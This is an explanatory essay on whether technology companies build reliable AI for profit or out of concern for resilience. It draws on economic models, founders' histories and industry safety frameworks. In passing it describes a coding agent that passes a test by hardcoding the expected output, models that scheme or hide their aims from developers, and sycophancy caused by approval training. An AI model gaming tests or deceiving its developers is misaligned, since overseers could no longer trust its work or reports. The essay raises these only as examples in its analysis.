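# Why technology companies build reliable and trustworthy AI: business value or a wish for resilience

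## What the question means and how a company's motive can be tested

Large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers and engineers to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable, secure and trustworthy. People disagree about why. Some say that reliable AI sells better. Others say that the people doing the work want AI, and the society that depends on it, to withstand failure. A third group thinks that competition determines how much of this work gets done, whatever anyone inside the companies wants. The answer matters because if companies do safety work only when it is profitable, outsiders who want more of it will have to change the companies' financial incentives.

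Work on making AI reliable rarely reveals the company's motive, as a flaw in a customer-service chatbot platform shows. Google sells Dialogflow CX, a platform that other businesses use to build chatbots for customer support, financial services and health care. The security firm Varonis found a serious flaw in it in November 2025, and Google issued a patch in June 2026, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Before the patch, an attacker who had taken over one chatbot could have secretly read its conversations, posed as the bot and asked people for passwords or insurance details. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had done so.

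The businesses that rent the platform wanted that patch, since a chatbot that leaks passwords is a bad product. The people who type into those chatbots also benefited, though most of them pay Google nothing and many don't know whose software they are using. The patch is therefore consistent with both the view that Google acts for money and the view that its engineers care about the public.

Sometimes the benefit reaches people who do not use the product. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...*, describes Fernando, a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls and messages between August and October 2026 from strangers who took him for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop or a laser clinic. Where he could trace the mistake, the source was mostly Google's Gemini Flash model, which had given out his number as the business's. Google attributed the error to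 a possible hallucination, a false statement that a model makes up (Radar Digital, *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, 2026). If the model stopped inventing phone numbers, it would help the woman who was seeking a refund from her pharmacy, and it would also spare Fernando these calls and messages.

The woman had less at stake than Fernando, though. She lost a few minutes and could look elsewhere for the number. Fernando was never a customer, so he cannot switch to a better chatbot.

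### Robust, trustworthy, resilient

An AI system is *robust* if it keeps working as intended under unusual inputs, changed conditions or attack. A robust support chatbot understands misspelled questions and does not reveal another customer's records, even if a message contains instructions to do so.

*Trustworthy* asks for more: users and bystanders must have good grounds to rely on the system, because it is reliable, secure, honest and accountable. A chatbot that steers every caller, without fail, towards a dearer contract is robust and untrustworthy. (Whether people do in fact trust it is a separate matter. Plenty of people trust things they shouldn't.)

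*Resilience* is the ability of AI systems, and of the society that depends on them, to withstand and recover from errors, attacks and shocks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the word only to society, and its examples include offline backups and people who can keep a critical function running when an AI system fails. A hospital with a robust booking chatbot, one that almost never breaks down, still lacks resilience if it has dismissed its telephone staff and nobody can book when the chatbot does fail.

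The distinction between reliability that customers notice and protection of third parties, who neither bought the system nor use it, matters more for judging motive than any of these. Customers notice wrong answers and outages, and they complain or leave. They have much less reason to notice harm to somebody else. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that produces sexual images of real people without their consent. The person who asked for the picture got what he wanted, so the company sees no sign of a problem in his experience of the product, and a refusal would have disappointed him. His interests conflict with those of the person harmed by the picture, whereas the interests of buyers and third parties did not conflict in the case of the chatbot patch.

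### Who does the work

"Safety team" here means any company group whose job is to prevent harm from AI. People on these teams do quite different jobs, and companies divide those jobs differently.

Alignment researchers try to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In a typical week they might train a version of a model, test it for deception or flattery, and read the transcripts in which it went wrong. A standard method is to have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to give answers like the ones they rated highly. Bengio and colleagues note that optimising too much for approval can make a model sycophantic or deceptive, so alignment researchers also have to look for problems that their own methods cause.

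Responsible AI and ethics staff work closer to individual products. They review planned features for unfair treatment of some group or misuse of personal data, write documentation, and advise the engineers who will build the features. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work. It reports that the work has become more professional and routine, and that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines for it, but that practitioners often lack the training and organisational support to do it well, and the tools often don't suit the product.

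Trust and safety teams write the rules for users, review reports of abuse, adjust the filters that block harmful requests and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Much of this work protects third parties, and some of it annoys paying customers.

Security engineers protect the company's systems, including its model files, from theft and intrusion. They stage mock attacks, sort reports of weaknesses and write patches. Varonis submitted its finding to Google as one such report, through a programme that rewards outsiders for disclosing flaws.

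Some of these jobs contribute more directly to the company's income than others. Business buyers ask about security before they sign, so a security team can usually name the sales it protects. A trust and safety team that closes a paying customer's account to protect a stranger has a harder time justifying its budget. Alignment research can serve both income and safety, because a model that does what its users intend is easier to sell and, researchers hope, less likely to do serious harm. A company's total spending on "safety" is therefore little evidence of its motive unless we know which of these jobs the money pays for.

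### Three things people call a company's motive

A company has no mind, and people who argue about its motive are often talking about different things.

The question may be about what individual researchers and engineers want. An engineer may patch a chatbot because she is thinking of a patient who might type an insurance number into it, because she enjoys hard problems, or because the task is on her list. Most of the evidence on this comes from interviews, and people describing their own motives have some reason to sound conscientious. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people at their work.

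People who ask about a company's motive may mean what its leaders say and believe. Leaders may not believe what they say about safety, since their words also reach investors, job applicants and lawmakers, all of whom may reward them. Critics use *safetywashing* to mean presenting ordinary product improvement, or publicity, as progress on safety. Even sincere belief is not decisive evidence of motive, because a founder whose fortune is in the company's shares will find it easy to believe that the world is safest if that company wins.

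Or they may mean what the organisation's incentives reward, whether or not anyone intended the result: which projects get staff, who gets promoted, and whether anyone can stop a launch. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) studied product managers, who decide what goes into a product and when it ships, and reports that their incentives have traditionally centred on shipping. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a manager took a given protective step were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high as where no favourable condition was present. Where the company had written principles, the figures ranged from 1.83 for steps on data privacy to 7.06 for taking training. These are correlations, and conscientious managers may well seek out companies with committed leaders, so the figures probably overstate the effect of a change of leadership. But they fit the study's interviews, which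 suggest that without organisational incentives a manager acting alone can take only some of the steps.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) similarly concludes, from practitioners' accounts of their workplaces, that ethical failings come less from individual indifference than from structural and psychological pressures. The practitioners described cultures that put speed, scale and measurable performance ahead of ethical reflection. The study's conclusion is plausible, though people who work on a product that did harm have an obvious reason to blame the organisation.

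So a company can employ many people who care about strangers and still reward them for something else. Motives at one level can also affect decisions at another. If skilled researchers refuse to work for a company that neglects safety, leaders who care only about profit will fund safety research to hire them, and the researchers' private wish becomes business value for the company. *Business value* here means anything that raises a company's expected profit, directly through sales or indirectly through reputation, hiring, lower legal risk or lighter regulation.

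### Why the informative cases are the expensive ones

If either of two motives would have been enough to make a company act, we can't tell from the action which one did. Google would patch Dialogflow CX even if it didn't care about the public, because its customers would be furious otherwise. But a company that cared about the public might patch it even if customers weren't angry.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company interested only in profit would patch a flaw that is profitable to fix 95 times in 100, and that a company whose leaders also care about outsiders for their own sake would do so 98 times in 100. Seeing the patch multiplies the odds in favour of the caring company by 98/95, or about 1.03, which is almost no change. Now suppose that the profit-seeker would adopt a money-losing safeguard 10 times in 100, by miscalculation or for some gain that outsiders cannot see, and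 that the caring company would adopt it 50 times in 100. Seeing that safeguard multiplies the odds by five. An observer may therefore learn less from a hundred profitable patches than from one decision that cost the company money, since the patches are not independent of each other.

A worthwhile safeguard can lose money because the company that pays for it may collect only a small part of the benefit. The rest is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a company's action that falls on people outside the transaction. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10,000, saves it $4,000 in complaints and repairs, and saves other people $50,000 in harm. The net gain to everyone together is $44,000, but the company loses $6,000. If it looks only at its own accounts, it will leave the safeguard out. The people who would have benefited are mostly not its customers and have no easy way to pay it to include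 the safeguard. Economists call this a market failure, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to be worst where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

The outsiders who benefit can include other companies. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a firm that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it, as businesses build chatbots on Google's platform. The supplier may spend less on safety than would be best even for the industry's profits, because it is not fully paid for the benefit it creates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because its benefits spill over to others while its costs are fixed and come up front.

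The numerical example also shows what a costly decision reveals. Let *w* be the weight that the company's decision gives to a unit of benefit for outsiders, compared with a unit of its own profit. The company adopts the safeguard if

4 + 50*w* > 10,

that is, if *w* is greater than 0.12. A company that adopts it has acted as though a dollar of harm to strangers counts for at least 12 cents of its own money. A company that declines has acted as though it counts for no more than that, which still leaves room for some concern. If the safeguard had saved the company 15 instead of 4, it would have paid for itself at *w* = 0, and its adoption would say nothing about *w* at all.

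In practice, the company's saving of 4 is hard to estimate. An outsider can see that a company delayed a product or turned down a contract and can roughly estimate the cost, but the gains may be indirect. If the safeguard also impressed regulators or helped recruit staff, the company may really have saved 12, which would make the apparent sacrifice an investment. Publicity makes the motive even harder to judge, because a sacrifice that everyone hears about can work as advertising. The law can also give the company a financial motive, since a company that expects courts to make it pay more than 6 of the 50 in damages will adopt the safeguard even if it has no concern for anybody.

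Business value is such a broad idea that a determined sceptic can find some indirect gain behind any decision once it has been made. The claim that companies act only for profit then predicts nothing. A fair test has to estimate the gains from what the company could have known at the time, before looking at what it chose. The best decisions to test are those where the cost was large, the likely reward was small or distant, and the company had a real chance to do otherwise.

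Refusals to fund a safeguard also need careful interpretation. The weight *w* describes a decision rather than any person, so it doesn't reflect the views of an engineer who argued for the safeguard and was overruled. Leaders who would gladly spend the 10 may also hold back because they fear losing the market to a less careful rival, or because they think they owe shareholders the money. Some AI companies have tried to ease this obligation to shareholders by becoming public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

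## The view that companies build reliable AI because it pays

On one view, companies pay for AI safety research for the same reason carmakers fit good brakes. People won't buy a car that doesn't stop, and crashes are expensive. Those who hold this view think a company whose staff cared only about profit would spend about as much on safety, and on about the same problems. They can still accept that some people at these companies have other motives.

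### What customers will pay for

Suppose a business asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, to write code that adds 8% sales tax. The business supplies a test that checks whether an input of 100 gives 108. A badly aligned agent can pass the test by writing code that returns 108 when the input is 100 and never calculates the tax. The code will then fail on invoices for other amounts. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that does this, so a company that trains the habit out of it is doing alignment research and product development at the same time. The same is true when a company trains an agent not to paste a client's home address into a public document or delete files it was told to leave alone.

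People who hold this view often add that failures like these limit what AI companies can sell more than any lack of ability does. In an invented example, a job costs a business $100 in wages. An agent can do the job, but an employee must then spend $60 worth of time checking the result, so the business will pay at most $40 for the agent. If better alignment cuts the checking to $10, the business will pay up to $90, even though the agent has no new abilities.

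Executives at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, say that reliability helps sell them. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying, "Businesses value trust and reliability." Kate Jensen, who ran the company's operations in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, follow instructions and rarely make things up. But Kahn also reports that Claude won business customers largely by outperforming its rivals at their tasks, above all at coding. We therefore can't tell from its sales how much buyers pay for safety as such, though this isn't a problem for the view that safety is simply part of a good product.

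Reliability also has to be hard to achieve, or no company could profit from being better at it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI models are very difficult to control and that "we grow them more than we build them", meaning that developers train models without specifying how each one will behave. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the argument from the companies that make AI to the businesses that use it. It predicts that market forces will be the main reason people keep control of AI systems at work, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

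Whether trustworthy AI pays depends partly on who the customer is. Amodei argues that companies selling to consumers tend to end up earning money from their attention, through advertising, and so have a reason to make their products addictive, while companies selling to other businesses have less reason to do so. He has an interest in saying this because he runs a company that sells to businesses, but the point also follows from the view that companies build what pays, since customers don't always want a trustworthy product. A lonely man, for example, may want a chatbot that flatters him, and a company that gives him one satisfies him by making its product less trustworthy.

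Some safety research is hard to sell. Research on scheming, which means a model hiding its aims from its developers, does not help customers with their immediate work. Spending the same money on making the model faster or cheaper might well bring in more revenue. Defenders of the commercial view reply that most of the easy gains in speed and cost are gone because so many people have already worked on them, while some remain in alignment. They also argue that a business that lets an agent run its accounts has a strong reason to care whether the agent deceives it. This second argument is convincing for deception that a customer could detect or be harmed by, but much weaker for failures so rare that no customer has encountered them.

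### Critch's forecast

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, turned this reasoning into a forecast. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored areas of AI research out of ten on how neglected they had been in 2015, how neglected they were in 2020 and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. He also scored how much a contribution to each would help to prevent human extinction. He calls all the scores entirely subjective. Five of his ten areas show the pattern:

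| Research area | Helps prevent extinction | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning what people prefer | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Andrew Critch argues that robustness needs no help from outsiders because technology companies can't release AI products without it. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he applied the same reasoning to getting an AI system to do what its user wants: "that's not going to be neglected, because it's so profitable." Advertisers have always paid to learn people's preferences, and he counted the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict which films people would like, as an alignment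 problem.

Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he knew of no big company beating its rivals through better interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and that he saw no job advertisements for "transparency engineers". He expected both to change once engineers' poor understanding of their own systems began to delay the next product.

Critch was advising people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, and he told them that a new idea about robustness adds little if Google or Amazon would have paid for it anyway. He expects problems to stay neglected when they are both hard and unprofitable to solve, such as getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate, or preventing harm that is no one's fault in particular. He compares such harm to a patient's unexpected medical bill. The clinic's scheduler, the insurer, the doctor and the patient could each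 have checked that the insurance covered the visit, so each can blame someone else for a bill that none of them wanted.

One of Critch's calculations suggests why the reliability that customers want could fall short of what society needs. Suppose people will perform an operation a million times with AI, and one possible outcome is so bad that it must never happen. To be even 55% sure of avoiding it every time, each operation must be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%, or six failures in ten million. At that rate, a business that performs the operation a thousand times a year would see a failure about once in 1,700 years. At a rate ten times worse, it would see one about every 170 years. No buyer would notice the difference from experience, so it is hard to see who would pay for the extra reliability.

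In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed the low score for robustness. He and Critch disagreed about what companies do with an improvement. Suppose buyers will accept one error in a thousand tasks. On Critch's account, the company launches when its product reaches that level, so a better training method moves the launch from September to March, and the product still makes one error in a thousand. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities, such as reliability and speed. With a better method, the company would launch a product that is somewhat slower but more reliable than it would otherwise have been. Critch answered that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly right.

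Either way, the company pays for the research. But if Critch is right, the public benefits much less, because companies seeking profit make a product reliable enough to sell and then use further gains to launch earlier. Neither of them offered data on actual launches, and the answer probably differs between products. A company that makes surgical robots can sacrifice less reliability for speed than one that makes recipe chatbots.

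### How much safety the profit motive buys

Tsoy formalizes the commercial view with the example of competing travel agencies that rent a language model from one provider for their customer-service chatbots. The provider and the agencies care only about profit. A chatbot may give a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or gets it fined. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency then decides how much more safety training to do with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for travellers.

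An agency's cost per sale, including the cost of accidents, is

c = a + b/n^β.

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, *b* is the extra cost at *n* = 1, and β sets how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. The formula's shape comes from scaling laws, which describe the regular way a model's errors fall as its training data grows. If *a* = 0.30, *b* = 0.02 and β = 1, with all costs measured as a fraction of the highest price any traveller would pay, the cost is 0.32 at *n* = 1, 0.31 at *n* = 2 and 0.305 at *n* = 4. Each doubling needs twice as much new data as the last one and saves half as much, so every agency eventually stops adding data, at a point that depends on how much a saving of 0.01 is worth to it.

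Let there be two agencies, and leave the provider's fee out for the moment. Set the substitutability of their services at 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that they don't compete at all and 1 means that travellers see no difference between them. If the agencies sell the quantities *q*₁ and *q*₂, the first can charge

p₁ = 1 − q₁ − 0.5q₂.

Company 1 chooses *q*₁ to maximize its profit, (p₁ − c₁)q₁, which gives q₁ = (1 − c₁ − 0.5q₂)/2. When both companies have the same cost c, each sells 0.4(1 − c) and earns 0.4(1 − c) on every sale, so each company's profit per unit of market size is (0.4(1 − c))².

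At a cost of 0.32 that comes to 0.0740, and at 0.31 to 0.0762. If both agencies cut their costs, each therefore gains about 0.0022. If only one does so, it gains about 0.0029, because it also takes business from its rival, which loses about 0.0007. Before the cost of the extra training, the change in an agency's profit is:

| | Rival does no extra training | Rival does extra training |
|---|---|---|
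| Agency does no extra training | 0 | −0.0007 |
| Agency does extra training | +0.0029 | +0.0022 |

If the extra training costs each agency 0.0025, it is worth buying whatever the rival does. Before that cost, an agency that trains gains 0.0029 if its rival does not. If the rival trains, the agency gains 0.0022 by training too and loses 0.0007 by not training, a difference of 0.0029. Both agencies therefore buy the training, and each ends up 0.0003 worse off than if neither had. Part of what each one gains is money the other loses, which is why the client firms invest more in safety than is best for the industry's profit.

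That is "too much" only from the shareholders' perspective. Under Tsoy's formulas, with two agencies, the same substitutability and β = 1, the agencies aim for about 15% more safety data than would maximize industry profit, but about 13% less than would be best for the industry and its customers together. Competition can push investment above that second level too, but only when many firms sell similar products; at a substitutability of 0.5, it takes eight firms.

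Even this joint measure doesn't include the direct harm that travellers suffer in accidents. Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix and finds that including it doesn't always raise the best level of safety investment. Safer chatbots lower the agencies' costs, so the agencies sell more, and more sales lead to more of the accidents that no training can prevent.

The provider's position is different because, in the basic version of the model, it bears none of the cost of accidents. It profits from safety only when it can charge more for a safer language model. Suppose the agencies do no safety training of their own, and an improvement by the provider would lower each agency's cost from 0.32 to 0.31. Together the agencies would gain 0.0044. Each would pay up to about 0.0029 extra for the improved language model, since an agency without it would face a stronger rival. If the provider charges flat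 subscriptions and can bargain for half of that amount from each agency, it collects 0.0029 in all. If the improvement costs 0.0035, the provider will not make it, even though it would raise the industry's total profit by 0.0009.

The agencies would benefit from jointly paying the provider for the improvement, but each bargains alone. The shortfall isn't inevitable, because in this example a provider with more than about three quarters of the bargaining power would collect more than the whole 0.0044 and have a reason to invest too much.

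If the agencies do train their own chatbots, the provider's effort partly replaces theirs. Each agency has a target level of safety and does only the training still needed to reach it. Extra work by the provider then saves the agencies money without making any chatbot safer, until the provider's work alone exceeds their target. Some advisers to charitable funders of AI safety research similarly argue that if a donor pays for work that companies would soon have done themselves, the companies do less of it.

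Tsoy also varies the set-up. If a regulator redivides the existing liability for accidents between the provider and the agencies, safety stays the same, because the provider recovers its new costs through the fee. Adding more providers lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment, provided that switching is costly for agencies. If the agencies can instead run a freely available model themselves, they generally end up with less safety training, because no provider is doing work that benefits them all at once.

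All of this is theory, with no data on real companies. It also favors the commercial view by assuming that accidents always cost the client firm something and that more safety training never makes the language model less useful. In practice, a filter that blocks dangerous requests will also block some innocent ones and annoy the people who made them.

Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors that happen often enough for a firm to learn what they cost and how fast training reduces them. A company has no such record for catastrophes, and it cannot lose more than it owns. The speaker in the recorded talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* imagines a system that would earn its maker a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. If the company is worth $100 billion, its expected loss from that chance is only $100,000. With about eight billion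 people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

The same speaker calls the period when companies are most tempted by such bargains the "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is useless, so its maker has no incentive to release it. Once it is partly aligned, it does a great deal of useful work and the incentive to release it is huge, though nobody yet has good grounds to trust it. If that is right, the commercial pressure for alignment that Critch described can bring companies into this period. Whether it also gets them out depends on whether customers would pay for the remaining improvement in alignment.

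### Reputation, hiring, investors and regulators

Safety can also pay without any customer asking for it. Self-driving cars are the usual example. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay compares four companies. Waymo, known for caution, had the best safety results and led the market. Cruise put cars on the road more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulators' scrutiny, at a cost that was still unclear. The essay argues that safety helped determine how each company fared. Four companies are a small sample, but a regulator's power to take away a licence is a plausible way for safety to affect a company's success.

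A profit-seeking company worried about its reputation would work hardest on harms that people can trace to it. When a car hits a pedestrian, people can see whose car it was. The essay contrasts this with social media, where many people blame the systems that choose what users see for harm to society, but researchers still dispute how much harm they do. The unwanted calls to Fernando, the Spanish engineer, fall somewhere between the two, since he could trace only some of them. Expectations also change. The essay notes that in the early decades of the car, people didn't regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility at all.

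A reputation for care also helps a company hire. According to Fortune (2026), engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors responded well to Amodei's public warnings and to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling more dangerous models. A company that needs all four groups therefore has a commercial reason to talk about catastrophe.

Talking about safety can backfire with some audiences. Fortune compares Anthropic with the airlines, which learned that raising a fear about their own product can do more damage than saying nothing. Telling passengers that a plane was safe made them think about crashes, so the airlines eventually stopped using the word "safe".

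A company that looks responsible may persuade lawmakers to leave it alone. It may also welcome new rules because it can meet them more easily than its rivals can. Kahn reports that David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, accused Anthropic of seeking this second advantage through "regulatory capture", by playing up the dangers of AI to win support for rules that it was best placed to follow. Kahn also describes how Anthropic's position hurt the company, including by drawing hostility from senior officials in Washington. The accusation could still be true, because a self-interested strategy can go badly, but an explanation of Anthropic's policy based on profit has to account for this damage as well as the hoped-for gain.

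Regulation can also give a company a reason to avoid some safety research. Critch points out that lawmakers rarely demand what looks technically impossible. If the methods for meeting a demand are ten years of research away, large companies can keep saying, sincerely or not, that nobody could meet it. A company that publishes a working method takes that excuse away from the whole industry, including itself. For example, a company that finds a cheap way to show why its model turned down a loan application gains a selling point with banks, but it also makes a law requiring such explanations more likely. For some safety problems, the drawback of likelier regulation could outweigh the commercial benefit, and a company that cared only about profit would then not work on them.

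### When the appearance of safety is enough

Sceptics often accept that companies are motivated by profit but doubt that this motive produces much real safety. Lawmakers, job applicants and newspaper readers mostly can't tell careful work from a good presentation, and the presentation is cheaper. This charge, closely related to safetywashing, is usually called *ethics washing*, which means making a show of ethical concern to win approval or avoid regulation while carrying on business as before.

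Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, raised a suspicion of this kind when interest in AI safety was growing fast. Major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while they cut the trust and safety teams that dealt with harm from existing products. A sceptic would expect this, because research on future dangers impresses outsiders without interfering with current products, while trust and safety teams get in the way of current business. But one would also expect it from leaders who sincerely thought the future dangers were greater, so the pattern alone doesn't settle the matter.

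Other critics accept that the work is real but doubt that it serves its stated purpose. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, calls product-building a "financial sidequest" for companies whose declared mission is to make powerful AI safe. It does not object to selling products, but warns that methods developed to make a chatbot useful for mundane tasks may be poorly suited to averting a catastrophe. This is close to Critch's point about robustness. The problem could exist even if the researchers are sincere and the company gets what it paid for.

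Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, denied in an interview that the company was engaged in "safety theater". On a podcast, he said that it was under an "incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made that pressure harder to bear. If so, at least some of the work costs more than it brings in, which is evidence against the view that all of Anthropic's safety work is good business. But a chief executive might say this even if the sacrifice were small.

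How far a profit-seeking company can get by on appearances depends on who is able to check. Suppose that real safety work costs 10 and a convincing show costs 2, and that either one brings in goodwill worth 12. The real work leaves a profit of 2 and the show a profit of 10. Now let there be a probability *p* that somebody exposes the show, at a cost to the company of 40. The show then earns 10 − 40*p* on average, and the real work is the better choice once *p* is above 0.2. (All these figures are invented.)

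*p* is close to 1 for the agent that cheats on a sales-tax test, because the customer's invoices come out wrong. It may be very low for a claim that next year's model won't help anyone build a weapon, since few outsiders can test the claim and the event may never happen. So the commercial view and the ethics-washing charge can both be right about the same company, which may do excellent work on failures that customers can detect and only pretend to address the rest.

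Employees make a show of safety harder to keep up than these numbers imply. If a company hires good safety researchers to impress the public, they will still do research, because that is why they took the job, and they can tell whether anyone uses the results. If nobody does, some of them will leave and say why, which raises *p*.

The other reply to the sceptics is that a self-interested company can plan for the long term. Successful companies often spend money on training staff or building a good working culture, which pays off over the next five years. The leaders of an AI company might fund alignment research for the same reason, because they expect to sell far more capable systems later and will need to control them. Suppose a research project costs $10 million now and has a 50% chance of producing a method worth $40 million to the company in five years. The expected gain is $20 million.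 If the company's investors want a return of 10% a year, that gain is worth $12.4 million today. This is more than the project costs, so even a company interested only in profit should fund it.

The reply works best for problems that will eventually hurt sales, and for methods that rivals can't easily copy. It also depends on investors accepting a low enough return. If they become nervous and want 25% a year, the same $20 million is worth only about $6.6 million today, and the project no longer pays. The company would then have good commercial reasons to cancel it, even though nobody there had changed their mind about the danger.

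## The view that a wish for resilience drives the work

Several founders of leading AI companies were worried about advanced AI years before anyone could make much money from it. People who think a wish for resilience drives safety work usually start from this history. On their account, many researchers and some leaders entered the field because they expected powerful AI to arrive with or without them, and wanted people to be able to rely on it and society to cope with it. Those who hold this view agree that reliable products sell, but see the sales as a way to pay for the work.

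### What the founders said they wanted

In about 2022, the blog Astral Codex Ten traced the origins of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that people who feared AI had started all three for safety reasons. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), wrote his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, has said he always imagined pausing work on performance as AI neared that level, so that researchers could analyse the systems in minute detail and perhaps prove things about them mathematically. The blog guessed that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one careful company, which could take its time checking its work because nobody would be close behind. But DeepMind's early slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which is a different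 emphasis.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founding statement said it was hard to imagine how much good human-level AI could do society, or how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project with similar values and a concern for safety that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A company that wanted only profit would have little reason to promise a rival its help, although the promise required nothing of OpenAI in 2018 and OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival qualified.

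Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that they presented as more careful. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives their reason: they thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, "but we aren't confident it will go well". The company also wrote a public purpose into its legal documents, which Willison (2026) compared. The 2021 version speaks of developing AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions of "the long term benefit of humanity". (How far such wording binds directors is a separate legal question.)

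People with the same fears supplied much of the early money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. Most of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022 came from rationalists and effective altruists, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rationalists aim to reason clearly, and effective altruists aim to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The two movements overlap, and many of their members fear AI.

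The same history can also reflect badly on the founders. As the blog points out, if DeepMind hoped to work without competition, OpenAI's creation probably ended that hope. Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive, defended building AI partly by arguing that it might help avert other disasters, such as an asteroid strike. But the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction from an asteroid at 0.0001% per century, and from building AI too fast at 10%, 100,000 times as high. Altman's argument is stronger for pandemics or nuclear war.

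### Why a careful company would join the race

Anthropic has given the fullest argument for why people who fear AI should build it. Its leaders call the last part of the argument the "race to the top". In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Very capable AI is probably coming soon, whether or not careful people help to build it.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so somebody has to do the research.
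3. Much of that research requires the most capable models.
4. Those models are expensive, so the researchers need a company that can hold its own against rivals.
5. If that company is careful and still succeeds, its rivals come under pressure to adopt the same practices.

Anthropic's 2023 essay gives several reasons to think research needs the best models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems of nearly human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. In debate, for example, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question for a person to judge, which doesn't help if neither copy can argue well. Renting a rival's model isn't enough, because researchers need access to a model's inner workings to examine or retrain it. In *The Checklist*, the Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" for the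 present stage, subject to safety constraints that he says could be very demanding.

For example, suppose one company tests each new model to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, and publishes the results. A journalist asks a rival why it doesn't do the same. A bank adds a question about such tests to its purchasing form, and a researcher with two job offers picks the company that runs them. Soon the rival finds it easier to run the tests than to keep explaining why it doesn't.

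This works even if the rival's leaders don't care about biological weapons, because they respond to publicity, sales and hiring, which are all forms of business value. So the argument relies on the profit motive in every company except the first, and people who make it can accept most of the commercial view of the industry.

Anthropic admits that even safety-minded research could hasten the release of dangerous technology. It said it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable. It also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

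Whether the plan does good on balance depends on whether the careful company's example reduces risk by more than its entry adds. In an invented example, four existing companies each have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is roughly 16% (adding the chances is close enough when they are small). A fifth, more careful company enters with a 2% chance. The extra competition makes the other four hurry, which raises each of their chances to 5% and the total to 22%. To bring the total back to 16%, the newcomer's example must lead each rival to cut its risk to 3.5%, which is lower than the 4% it had before the newcomer arrived.

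The calculation changes if the careful company is already among the leaders and is deciding whether to drop out. An Astral Codex Ten post considers whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to build it in 2044. According to the post, OpenAI would probably try whatever safety methods existed by then, even if they took extra time and money, and Facebook would probably do less. The post adds that the dates are made up, and that if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years of safety research might matter more than which company built it.

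### What rivals copied

The best example of a practice that spread is the *safety framework*, a company's published rules for testing its strongest models and restricting them if they prove dangerous. Anthropic announced in March 2023 that it would make such a public commitment and let an outside organisation evaluate its models, and it published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

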